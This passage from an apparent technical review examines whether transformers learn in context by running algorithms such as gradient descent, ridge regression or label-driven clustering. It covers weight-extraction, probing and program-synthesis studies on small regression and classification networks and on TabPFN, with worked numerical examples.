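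The predictions were almost identical. The researchers also compared sensitivities, meaning how the prediction changes when the test input changes slightly, and these aligned almost perfectly too. For a linear predictor $\hat{y} = w \cdot x$, the sensitivity is $w$, so this comparison reveals the weights that the network has in effect learned from the prompt.

Two rules can agree on many prompts, as the comparison of a gradient step with ridge regression showed, so the researchers compared the trained and constructed weights directly. Doubling one pair of multiplied matrices and halving the other leaves a linear layer's output unchanged, so they first corrected for this difference in scale. They then averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as both originals, which would be surprising if the two worked differently. After the correction,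 the matrices also looked the same when plotted.

The trained layer also matched gradient descent outside the training conditions. When inputs or functions were larger than those in training, both got worse in the same way, which is harder to explain as coincidence than if both had done well. The researchers also applied the layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to be applied only once. It quickly diverged, as did repeated gradient descent. When the researchers scaled the updates by 0.75, both reduced the loss at the same rate over 50 steps.

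The extraction is nearly complete for one linear layer. We know what the layer stores and how it updates those values, and the written rule gives the network's answers on new tasks. The researchers didn't swap stored variables between prompts, but that matters less because they matched the weights directly.

The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a single linear attention layer can compute only a narrow range of functions. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a gradient step is the best of these for this kind of task. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) cites a further proof that training converges to a version of this step that rescales the inputs.

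### Deeper networks and standard attention

Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that they call GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\, x_j$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated entries whose squares sum to 10 and 1 across the examples. A gradient step with a step size of 0.1 learns the first entry's weight completely but only 10% of the second's. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the entries shrink to 0.5 and 0.95 of their original size, and the sums of squares become 2.5 and about 0.9. A step size of 0.4 then learns the first weight completely and 36% of the second.

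GD++ matched a two-layer network in which both layers shared their weights, and averaging the weights again did not raise the loss. It also described a five-layer network with separate weights almost perfectly, once the researchers chose a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for every layer. But averaging the weights raised the loss of the five-layer network, so the evidence for that network comes mainly from its predictions and sensitivities.

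*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum post about this work, questions the new variant, GD++, on two grounds. The extra parameters gave the researchers room to adjust the algorithm until it fit, and if GD++ is better, it seems odd that one-layer networks learned plain gradient descent. One-layer networks can't benefit from GD++ because a layer changes $x$ and $y$ at the same time, so the reshaped inputs help only the next layer. The concern about free parameters is fair, although ten numbers are not many for describing a five-layer network's predictions on thousands of tasks.

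The fit is weaker with softmax attention, which nearly all language models use. A single softmax head couldn't match a gradient step at all. When scores are small, softmax weights are roughly proportional to one plus the score, so the head adds an unwanted average of the outputs to the useful sum. Two heads did much better because one can cancel the other's unwanted average, but standard transformers still matched the construction less closely than linear ones.

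The setup also puts each input and its output in one token, which language doesn't do. When the researchers gave them separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before the network's loss fell, the first layer's result for each token began to depend on the next token but not on the others. This suggests that the first layer copies each output next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. The researchers could train this network only when the first layer used softmax.

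With an MLP layer before the attention layer, the same mechanism can fit curves. The MLP turns each input into new features, and attention takes a gradient step on a linear model of those features. On sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, the trained network closely resembled an MLP trained to fit each wave after one gradient step on its output layer.

### Training only on the next item

All these networks had regression as their training task. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues asked whether a similar learner appears when a network only has to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item $s_{t+1}$ was the previous item $s_t$ multiplied by a matrix, and every sequence had its own matrix. The network would have to build its own training examples from neighbouring items and then choose a matrix $\Phi$ that makes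 this loss small:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

The first layer did pair up neighbouring items. After this layer, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the vector at the current position. When the sequence showed only part of the system's state, so that one earlier item no longer held enough information, probes could recover about four earlier items.

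To study the later layers, the researchers first used networks with only linear attention and gave them ready-made pairs. A one-layer network again implemented a gradient step almost exactly. For a six-layer network, they found a formula with 16 parameters per head, compared with 3,200 in the original, and could blend it with the trained weights at almost no loss. The formula runs independently and gives the network's answers, which meets one test of extraction. But the researchers found it hard to interpret, and a reader can't learn from it in any useful sense what the learning rule is.

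They therefore fell back on probes at every layer. One kind predicted the next item, the network's target. The other predicted the current item after preconditioning, which means multiplying it by the inverse of a matrix that summarizes how the inputs vary:

$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} s_t$$

Here the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier items. In the regression example, the squared inputs of (1, 2) and (2, 4) sum to 5, so preconditioning the test input 3 without a penalty gives 3/5 = 0.6. Multiplying by $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ gives the exact answer, 6, in a single step. With a penalty term of 5, the preconditioned input is 0.3 and the answer is 3, as in ridge regression. A network that preconditions its input well and then takes one suitably scaled gradient step therefore computes ridge regression.

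Both kinds of probe grew more accurate with depth and sequence length, in linear networks and in standard transformers with softmax and MLP layers. The target probe's success is weak evidence, because the probe would also succeed on any network that refines its prediction layer by layer. The preconditioning probe is more specific, because few algorithms need the quantity it decodes, but it can't show that later layers use that quantity. In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) called the probe result he showed "cherry picked".

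Two other findings support the account. As sequence length increased, the error of 3-layer and 7-layer transformers fell almost exactly as it did for 3 and 7 steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformers. They also replaced individual softmax layers with linear layers trained to imitate them. When the items had high enough dimension, replacing any layer except the first reduced accuracy only slightly, which is consistent with the first layer copying and later layers computing something close to linear attention.

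When the researchers gave these networks ordinary regression prompts, which had not been part of training, the error rose briefly and then fell as examples were added. Large language models sometimes show the same early rise. The account also explains this rise. The networks still paired every item with the next one, so they treated each output as if it predicted the following, unrelated input. Least-squares regression on the same overlapping pairs showed the same rise.

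### Ridge regression, Newton's method and Bayesian averaging

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a different account of how transformers handle regression prompts. They trained standard transformers with softmax attention, MLP layers and separate tokens for inputs and outputs. They proved that such a network could implement either a gradient step or an update to a ridge regression solution, then compared the predictions of a trained 16-layer network with those of several textbook methods.

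On noiseless problems with eight-number inputs, the network's predictions were very close to those of ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. One gradient step and nearest-neighbour methods matched the network much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many functions fit the data exactly, so the methods differ most here. The network's predictions matched those of the solution with the smallest weights, which is the one least squares conventionally chooses.

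With noisy outputs, ridge regression fit best, and the best penalty was the Bayes-optimal one, the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the functions' weights. If the noise variance is five times the variance of the slopes, the penalty is 5. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit a slope of 2 exactly, but the best estimate is then a slope of 1, because noise could easily have produced them from a flatter line.

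One-layer transformers behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though they didn't match it very closely. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. The poor fit at one layer doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-perfect match that von Oswald and colleagues found, because their one-layer network received each input already joined to its output, while this one also had to join them.

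Akyürek and colleagues also probed for the intermediate quantities these methods compute. In a network trained on four-number inputs, probes could recover $X^\top Y$, the many-input version of $\sum x_i y_i$, from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which an algorithm would need them. Probes recovered $X^\top Y$ much less well from a control network that was trained on a single fixed function and so had nothing to learn from the prompt. However, a small nonlinear probe recovered both quantities better than a linear one, unlike in the researchers' own constructions.

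Other researchers have proposed that deep transformers use faster methods. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* cites several papers suggesting that they can run higher-order algorithms such as Newton's method, which takes account of how steeply the gradient itself changes. For a single slope, one version keeps an estimate $a$ of $1/\sum x_i^2$, improves it by the rule $a \leftarrow a(2 - a\sum x_i^2)$, and uses $a\sum x_i y_i$ as the slope. With the two familiar examples and a starting value of $a = 0.1$, the predictions for a test input of 3 are:

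| After layer | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

A two-layer network that predicts 3 and then 4.5 could be running either gradient descent or Newton's method. The two methods give different predictions in deeper networks, because in this example gradient descent halves the error at each step, while Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains.

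Another theory of in-context learning, which *Context Collapse* (2026) lists alongside gradient descent, is that transformers average over all the hypotheses that fit the prompt, giving more weight to the more likely ones. On these regression tasks, with normally distributed weights and noise, this average is exactly the ridge regression prediction, so the outputs alone don't show whether a network averages over slopes or computes one slope with a formula.

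Many of the proposed algorithms reach the same least-squares solution. Gradient descent gets there with enough steps, Newton's method with a few, and gradient descent with ideal preconditioning in one. They differ in their intermediate steps, so an extraction has to recover those steps correctly.

The rule also depends on the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that if inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a network can learn to rescale those directions in advance and then need fewer steps on typical prompts. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) studied functions that use only a few of their inputs. It reports that the first layer preprocesses the examples and conjectures that later layers run something like gradient descent on the result. An extracted rule may therefore include constants that suit only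 the kind of data the network trained on.

### The step to language models

None of these networks had processed a sentence of ordinary text. The claim that language models learn by gradient descent on their activations comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They started from the fact that a gradient step on a linear layer adds a term to the layer's output that looks like linear attention:

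$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is its error signal, scaled by the learning rate. A linear attention head computes $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$, which has the same form, with values $v_i$ in place of error signals, keys $k_i$ in place of training inputs and a query $q$ in place of the new input. Dai and colleagues concluded that when a prompt contains examples, the attention layers apply "meta-gradients" to the model. They compared the effects of giving GPT models examples in a prompt and fine-tuning them on the same examples, and found the effects more similar than expected by chance.

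The equation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because every linear attention head has this form, whatever it computes. A head performs gradient descent only if its values are the error signals of some loss, which has to be shown separately. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* makes this objection and several others about the experiments. Dai and colleagues made fine-tuning resemble in-context learning by taking one step per example, in the same order, and updating only the key and value matrices, so some of the similarities they list follow from that design. Their comparison with random updates is also a weak test, because random changes usually make a model worse, while fine-tuning and in-context examples both improve it. Any two changes that improve a model might resemble each other more than they resemble random changes.

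The post also questions what the loss would be. For regression examples, squared error is the obvious choice. But for a prompt that lists France and Paris, then England and London, then Germany, it is unclear what small model a language model would train, how it would derive a loss from the text, and whether it would do so for every prompt. The language model has probably already learned Germany's capital, so it mainly needs to recognize the task.

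In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object to the evidence from small transformers because the experiments train networks explicitly to learn in context, whereas language models acquire the ability without being trained for it. They also argue that the hand-built weights in the theoretical work have properties that real language models' weights lack.

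The next-token experiments partly answer the first objection, since regression was never those networks' training task. But every sequence followed a new linear rule, so a network could predict well only by learning that rule from the sequence. Predicting ordinary text well takes many other skills. The original regression paper suggested that its findings would explain only part of in-context learning. In his 2023 talk, von Oswald said that the group didn't really study the hypothesis in language models.

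Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, tried to compare in-context learning with fine-tuning more fairly. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on error signals from later layers. A model reading a prompt can't do this, because its early layers finish before the later ones start. They designed a gradient procedure that respects this order, and it resembled in-context learning significantly more than the standard procedure did. This makes gradient descent a more plausible description of in-context learning, but the resemblance does not establish what the loss, the stored variables and the update are.

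Later research has not settled the question. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot products between inputs with another measure of similarity. *Context Collapse* (January 2026) presents gradient descent and averaging over hypotheses as separate theoretical perspectives and treats neither as established for language models.

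*Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an undated and unfinished write-up, describes giving Llama 3 8B regression prompts in which it had to predict a nonlinear function of four inputs. The model sometimes beat standard regression methods, but probes on its residual stream gave no strong evidence that it used any particular method. The write-up concludes that there was no clear sign of mesa-optimization, although earlier passages speak as if there were. Failed probes are weak evidence that mesa-optimization is absent, and the draft is too informal to carry much weight, but it does test the hypothesis in a language model, which is the case that matters.

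### Where sparse autoencoders could help

The regression studies did not use SAEs, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that trains one on a regression transformer. SAE work on in-context learning has concentrated on language models. Examples are *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025), which studies reinforcement learning tasks.

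An SAE would add little in the smallest networks, because the tokens in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues have only eleven entries, and the researchers know what each one means. An SAE is also poorly suited to the stored variables, because it assumes that few features are active at once, while nearly every example has a nonzero leftover error. Since latents can't be negative, an SAE would also need at least two of them to represent one signed error.

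The standard transformers of Akyürek and colleagues would be a better test, because their vectors have hundreds of entries whose meanings nobody chose, and the true $X^\top Y$ and least-squares weights can be calculated for every prompt. Researchers could check whether any latents track those quantities, and whether changing the latents changes the predictions as least squares would require. The quantities may well be spread over many latents with no obvious labels, because a latent is a linear readout with a threshold, and linear probes did worse than nonlinear ones in these networks.

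## Small transformers trained on classification: an update rule read from the weights

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort points into classes, put the weights into a form simple enough to read, and wrote down the update rule they found there, without using an SAE. The regression studies, by contrast, mostly started from a known algorithm and checked whether trained networks matched it.

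### The task and its symmetries

Every prompt contains 64 examples from three classes. Each input is a list of seven random numbers, and each class has a direction in the same seven-dimensional space. An input belongs to the class whose direction has the largest dot product with it. The directions change with every prompt and are not part of the network's input. The classes have no gap between them, so some examples lie very close to a boundary, which makes the task harder.

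Each token has ten entries: seven for the input and three for the label, such as (0, 1, 0) for class 2. The test token's label entries start at zero, and after the last layer they hold the network's scores for the three classes. The transformers have one, two or five layers, each with one softmax attention head that attends only to the examples. Lutz and colleagues left out MLP layers and layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers include. The networks were about as accurate as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard ways of fitting straight boundaries, and deeper networks were more accurate.

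Some changes to a prompt shouldn't affect the answer. Swapping the names of classes 1 and 2 throughout changes only the name of the correct answer. Reordering the seven input entries in the same way in every token doesn't change the answer at all. Neither does rotating all the inputs together, because the hidden directions can rotate with them and keep every dot product the same. Lutz and colleagues imposed the relabelling and reordering symmetries but not the rotation symmetry.

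An ordinary network's outputs can follow these symmetries even if its weights don't show them. Many sets of weights produce the same outputs, and nothing in training favors a set with a clear structure. Plots of the ordinary networks' weights showed little pattern.

### Making the weights readable

During training, the researchers shuffled the seven input entries and the three label entries before each attention layer, ran the layer, and undid the shuffle before adding the result back. They drew a new random shuffle for each layer and prompt. A fixed shuffle would have had no effect, because the weights could have compensated for it. With random shuffles, a weight that treats the third input entry differently acts on a random entry each time, so the network can't rely on it. The trained weights treated the entries so evenly that the researchers could stop shuffling after training.

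Two 10-by-10 matrices determine what each layer does. One combines the query and key matrices and produces the attention scores, and the other determines what the layer copies. A matrix that treats all input entries alike and all label entries alike can contain at most six different numbers, so the shuffling accounts for much of the regularity in these matrices. But training also brought three of the six numbers close to zero: the one that mixes different input entries and the two that mix inputs with labels. Rotational symmetry would require exactly these three to be zero, although nobody imposed it.

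That left three numbers per matrix. One of them, which mixes the label entries, settled near the value that subtracts the average of the three entries from each. The researchers fixed it at that value and replaced every matrix with the closest one of this form:

$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} \alpha I_7 & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma\left(I_3 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right) \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left block multiplies the inputs by $\alpha$. The bottom-right block centres the labels, so that (0, 1, 0) becomes (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), then multiplies them by $\gamma$. Each layer now has four numbers instead of 200: $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for the attention scores, and $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ for what the layer copies.

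### The two-line rule

Putting these matrices into the attention formula gives the whole rule. Token $j$ attends to example $i$ in the proportion

$$a_{ji} \propto \exp\left(\alpha\, x_j \cdot x_i + \gamma\, \bar{y}_j \cdot \bar{y}_i\right)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a centred label. Each layer then makes two updates:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha' \sum_i a_{ji}\, x_i$$

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \gamma' \sum_i a_{ji}\, \bar{y}_i$$

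In the formula for the proportions, the $\alpha$ term measures how similar the inputs are, and the $\gamma$ term measures whether the labels agree. At the start, $\bar{y}_j \cdot \bar{y}_i$ is 2/3 for two examples of the same class and −1/3 for examples of different classes. The same proportions determine both updates, so inputs and labels change together. The memory consists of all the examples' current inputs and labels, plus those of the test token.

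As a small example, suppose each input is a single number and there are two classes, with one example at 1 in class A and one at −1 in class B. The test input is 0.5. For easy arithmetic, let $\alpha = 1.10$, $\gamma = 2.40$, $\alpha' = 0.2$ and $\gamma' = 0.4$ in every layer. The centred labels are (0.5, −0.5) for A and (−0.5, 0.5) for B.

The test token has no label yet, so in layer 1 only the inputs count. Its scores are 1.10 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 for the A example and −0.55 for the B example, which softmax turns into 75% and 25%. The updates are:

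- Input: 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × −1) = 0.6
- Label entry for A: 0 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × −0.5) = 0.1
- Label entry for B: −0.1, by the same calculation with the signs reversed

The examples change too. For the A example, 99% of the attention goes to itself, because both its input and its label match. Its input grows from 1 to about 1.2, and its label changes from (1, 0) to about (1.2, −0.2). The B example changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

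| Layer | Test token's attention to the A example | Test input afterwards | Test label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.60 | (0.10, −0.10) |
| 2 | 90% | 0.79 | (0.33, −0.33) |

In layer 2, similarity between the inputs alone would give the A example 83% of the attention. The test token's new label, which already leans towards A, raises this to 90%, so a small initial preference reinforces itself from layer to layer.

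This is quite different from the gradient-descent construction for regression, in which the examples' outputs shrink as the layers account for more of them. The GD++ variant also moves the inputs, but without using the labels. Lutz and colleagues compare their rule to mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves each point to a weighted average of its neighbours, but in their rule the labels also help determine which points count as neighbours.

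### How well the rule fits

The researchers first had to show that shuffling during training hadn't produced a different kind of classifier. They compared the shuffled networks with ordinary ones on 10,000 tasks. After averaging over five training runs of each kind, the probabilities the two kinds gave to the correct class had an R² above 0.98, where R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. The class scores also responded similarly to small changes in the test input, with a rank correlation above 0.95. For small changes in the examples, the correlation was about 0.8. Two ordinary networks from different training runs agreed about as well with each other. For different prompts, the correlations were close to zero.

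The extracted rule did slightly worse. With three numbers per matrix, its outputs matched the ordinary transformer's with an R² of about 0.96, as did the shuffled network's outputs. With two numbers, the R² fell to about 0.9. The drop is puzzling because in this rule the third number only shifts all the class scores by the same amount, which shouldn't change the predicted probabilities.

An R² of 0.9 is a good result for a rule with 20 numbers in a five-layer network, and the rule runs outside the network on new tasks. But Lutz and colleagues took the rule from the shuffled network's weights and compared it with the ordinary network only by behaviour, so the ordinary network's weights remain unexplained. Von Oswald and colleagues could average their trained and constructed weights in the simplest regression networks, which is stronger evidence that two networks work in the same way.

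The study also doesn't compare its rule with rival rules. It uses logistic regression and the support vector machine as accuracy baselines, which doesn't show whether they give the same answers as the network on each prompt. Lutz and colleagues cite Zhang and Cao (2026) on transformers that perform logistic regression by normalized gradient descent, which would be an obvious rule to compare. They also didn't swap stored inputs or labels between prompts to see whether the answers changed as the rule predicts.

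It is also unclear why the rule works so well on this task. The researchers proved that a rule of this form can classify correctly when label agreement dominates the attention scores, because the classes drift apart and the test token moves with its own class. But the proof requires every pair of examples within the correct class to be more similar than any pair with one example inside the class and one outside. Random inputs will rarely satisfy this, because with three classes only two of the seven dimensions matter, so two members of a class can point in opposite directions along the other five. The proof also keeps the four numbers constant across layers, whereas training sets them separately for each layer.

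Under this rule, a test point can drift towards nearby examples before it has a label, so unlabelled points should improve accuracy by showing where the clusters are. The researchers tested this by training a five-layer transformer on prompts with eight labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled ones, after moving each input slightly towards its class direction. As predicted, accuracy rose from about 75% without unlabelled points to over 80% with them. When the researchers replaced those points with random noise, the transformer no longer outperformed a support vector machine trained on the labelled examples alone.

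Shuffled networks also developed the same weight pattern when 30% of the labels were wrong, and when classes depended on the nearest of several centres instead of on directions. This is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than it may seem, because the shuffling restricts the possible patterns in every case. The researchers could not find values for the rule's four numbers that let it reliably separate two intertwined spirals.

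### Symbolic regression on recurrent networks

Symbolic regression is another way to turn a network into a written rule. It searches through formulas built from a fixed set of operations, such as addition and multiplication, for a short one that reproduces a table of inputs and outputs. The search becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows, so researchers first have to find parts of the network with only a few meaningful inputs.

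Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), has four steps:

1. Train the smallest network that can do the task perfectly.
2. Rewrite its weights in a standard form that leaves its answers essentially unchanged.
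3. Look for hidden states that form tight clusters, which can stand for bits, or a regular grid, which can stand for whole numbers.
4. Tabulate how these bits or numbers change at each step, find formulas for the tables, and write the result as a Python program.

Michaud and colleagues' integer autoencoder finds whole numbers encoded in a network's hidden states. For example, hidden states of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 fit the formula 0.2 + 1.5*k*, where *k* is 1, 2, 4 and 5. Like an SAE, the integer autoencoder rewrites a vector in units that a person may be able to interpret, but it looks for whole numbers rather than a few active latents. In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carried bit. The resulting program used the schoolbook method of adding column by column and carrying.

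Step 2 addresses the same problem as the shuffling of Lutz and colleagues, but it works on the trained network itself, so there is no need to show that a second network behaves like the first. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when networks stored continuous quantities, as they did when reporting which number had appeared most often. This seriously limits its use for studying in-context learning, because the regression and classification networks also store continuous variables.

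### A transformer built for extraction

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation with a new network, the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each component appends its result to the list instead of adding it to existing values, so variables can't overlap. An attention head copies one number from one position. The MLP layers consist of small units that usually read two numbers and produce one. Components start training with soft mixtures of possible inputs, and a gradually falling "temperature" setting pushes each one to choose a single input.

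The researchers then use hypothesis testing to check whether each attention head consistently copies from a fixed distance back or consistently picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For MLP units, they record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to fit a formula. Finally, they trace back from the output to the original inputs, replacing every intermediate variable with its formula.

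One task was to report the parity of the last two bits, which is the same as their XOR. The extracted program copied the previous bit $x_{t-1}$ and computed

$$v = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

The output was −0.56*v* plus small multiples of the two bits. Multiplying this out gives almost exactly $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

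Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 29 tasks, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, after excluding those whose rules their symbolic operators couldn't express. Of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the programs extracted from it were perfectly accurate on 20, and MIPS was perfect on 21 by the researchers' count. The difference was binary addition, where the Discrete Transformer's program was 99% accurate. Neither method fully solved balanced parentheses, binary division by three or motion in a magnetic field, where the Discrete Transformer's programs were 98%, 67% and 2% accurate. The Discrete Transformer did better on the other five tasks, such as a moving average, which involve continuous values that MIPS can't handle, but its programs had small errors on all five.

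These programs are not in-context learning algorithms. A parity network computes parity for every sequence, so the task is in its weights and it doesn't learn the rule from the input. Even the tasks with a running total don't require an internal memory, because the network receives its earlier outputs in its input. To compute a cumulative sum, it only has to copy the last total and add the new number.

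The additional task closest to in-context learning required the network to use pairs from the input to return the value paired with a given key. The extraction worked almost perfectly, but only after the researchers added matching keys to the list of hypotheses for attention heads. They also had to bring back soft attention to handle averages over a whole sequence. The classification rule needs such an average over 64 examples in every layer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, with heads that copy single values, combining information from many positions may require more layers as sequences get longer.

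### The price of readability

Restricting a network can change the algorithm it learns. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a network that normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic in its MLP units. Without those units, it learned an attention head that picked the larger number directly. A network simulating a spring normally used its two most recent outputs, but when they hid those outputs, it learned a different but equivalent formula. A program extracted from a restricted network therefore describes that network, and an ordinary transformer may solve the same task differently. Weight-sparse transformers, which have most of their weights set to zero, involve a similar trade-off.

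The shuffling method changes the network less, but it requires knowing the symmetries in advance. The researchers wrote the data generator for the classification task, so they knew what every token entry meant. A language model's residual stream has no list of interchangeable entries, and swapping "hot" and "cold" in a sentence usually changes its meaning. The method also suits only rules that respect the symmetries in every layer. An ordinary network could treat the classes unequally in its middle layers and correct for this at the end. Lutz and colleagues leave open whether transformers sometimes need to break symmetry to solve a problem.

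Researchers can sometimes extract a program from a transformer without restricting how it is trained. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary small transformers and rewrote them in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The rewriting is exact if layer normalization can be replaced by a linear step, but the resulting programs are enormous, so they removed every part that could be deleted with little effect. For a four-layer network that found the most common character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

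Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. Among tasks where the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training, extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for the networks that could not handle longer inputs. One program copied a string by finding where the current token had appeared before and returning the token that followed it, a simple way of using information from the prompt. The researchers did not try regression or classification from examples. Their method works on tokens from a fixed alphabet, so it would need some adaptation before it could be used to look for the two-line rule in a classifier trained without shuffling.

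## TabPFN: a deployed model that learns each table in context

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Given labelled rows, such as patients with a diagnosis, and further rows without labels, it predicts the missing labels in one forward pass, without changing its weights. Its developers say version 2 outperformed every earlier method on tables of up to 10,000 rows. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that other benchmarks have since supported the claim.

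TabPFN is a strong test case because it does only in-context learning, so researchers don't have to separate the learning algorithm from grammar or factual recall. Version 2 was trained on synthetic tables, so it can't have memorized a hospital's records. People use TabPFN on real data in finance, healthcare and manufacturing, but researchers can also give it tables generated from a formula they chose, as they did with the small regression transformers.

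The studies below use different versions. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, compare their architectures:

| Version | Weights (classifier) | Blocks that learn from the table | One token holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 7.2 million | 12 | a cell or small group of cells |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 10.7 million | 24 (18 for regression) | a cell or small group of cells |
| TabPFN-3 | 53 million | 24, after 6 preparatory blocks | a whole row |

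In v2 and 2.5, each block has two attention steps. One moves information between columns within a row, and the other moves it between rows within a column. Information from the labelled rows can reach an unlabelled row only through attention between rows.

### The Bayesian reading

TabPFN v2 trained on about 130 million synthetic tables. To make each one, the developers drew a random causal model, in which every variable is a function of some other variables plus noise, and generated rows from it. They hid the labels of some rows and trained the network to give those labels a high probability. Zhang, Tan and colleagues explain that the best possible answer under this training is the posterior predictive distribution:

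$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int \pi(y \mid x)\, p(\pi \mid D)\, d\pi$$

$D$ is the labelled table, $\pi$ is one process that could have generated it, and $p(\pi \mid D)$ is the probability of that process given the table. The formula averages the predictions of all the processes, weighting each by this probability.

Suppose half the training tables come from process A, which labels 80% of rows "yes", and half from process B, which labels 20% "yes". A new table has three labelled rows: yes, yes, no. The probability of these labels is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under B, so the table came from A with probability 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. The probability that the next row is "yes" is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

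This describes what the network should output, not how it computes it. In the example, the answer depends only on the number of yeses minus the number of noes, so a network could store that difference and look up 0.68 without ever representing A or B. The Bayesian reading also makes it harder to distinguish recognizing a task from learning one, because TabPFN chooses among processes that its training covered, but there are far too many of them to list.

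For some tables, researchers can write down the ideal rule exactly. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for linear regression with uncorrelated columns, only some of which matter. The rule first computes, for each column $j$, the average product of its entries and the targets, $c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{ij} y_i$. This is the familiar $\sum x_i y_i$ divided by the number of rows. The coefficient for column $j$ is then

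$$\eta_j = \lambda\, q_j\, c_j$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 to allow for noise, and $q_j$ is the probability that column $j$ matters. If exactly one column matters, $q_j$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa c_j^2)$, where $\kappa$ depends on the number of rows and the noise.

With 50 rows, two columns and the noise level that Zhao and colleagues used, $\lambda$ is 0.96 and $\kappa$ is about 10.6. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the first column has a 90% probability of mattering and the second has a 10% probability, so the coefficients are 0.43 and 0.02. If both columns were known to matter, the coefficients would be 0.46 and 0.18. The ideal learner therefore has to estimate each column's relevance from the whole table.

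TabPFN v2 seems to do something similar. When Zhao and colleagues added seven useless columns for every original column in 42 real datasets, its median $R^2$ fell by only 0.0014, compared with 0.0713 for TabDPT, which uses one token per row. However, they compared only their own small transformers with the exact rule. On tables where one of ten columns mattered, the transformer with one token per cell came much closer to the rule than the one with one token per row. When all the columns mattered, the two did about equally well.

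### Probes for intermediate values

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) looked for intermediate results inside TabPFN v2. They gave it tables generated from $z = a \cdot b + c$ and trained linear probes to predict the product $a \cdot b$ from the activations of test rows. The probes' accuracy rose sharply at layer 6, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped at the final layer. They concluded that TabPFN computes the product first and then adds $c$.

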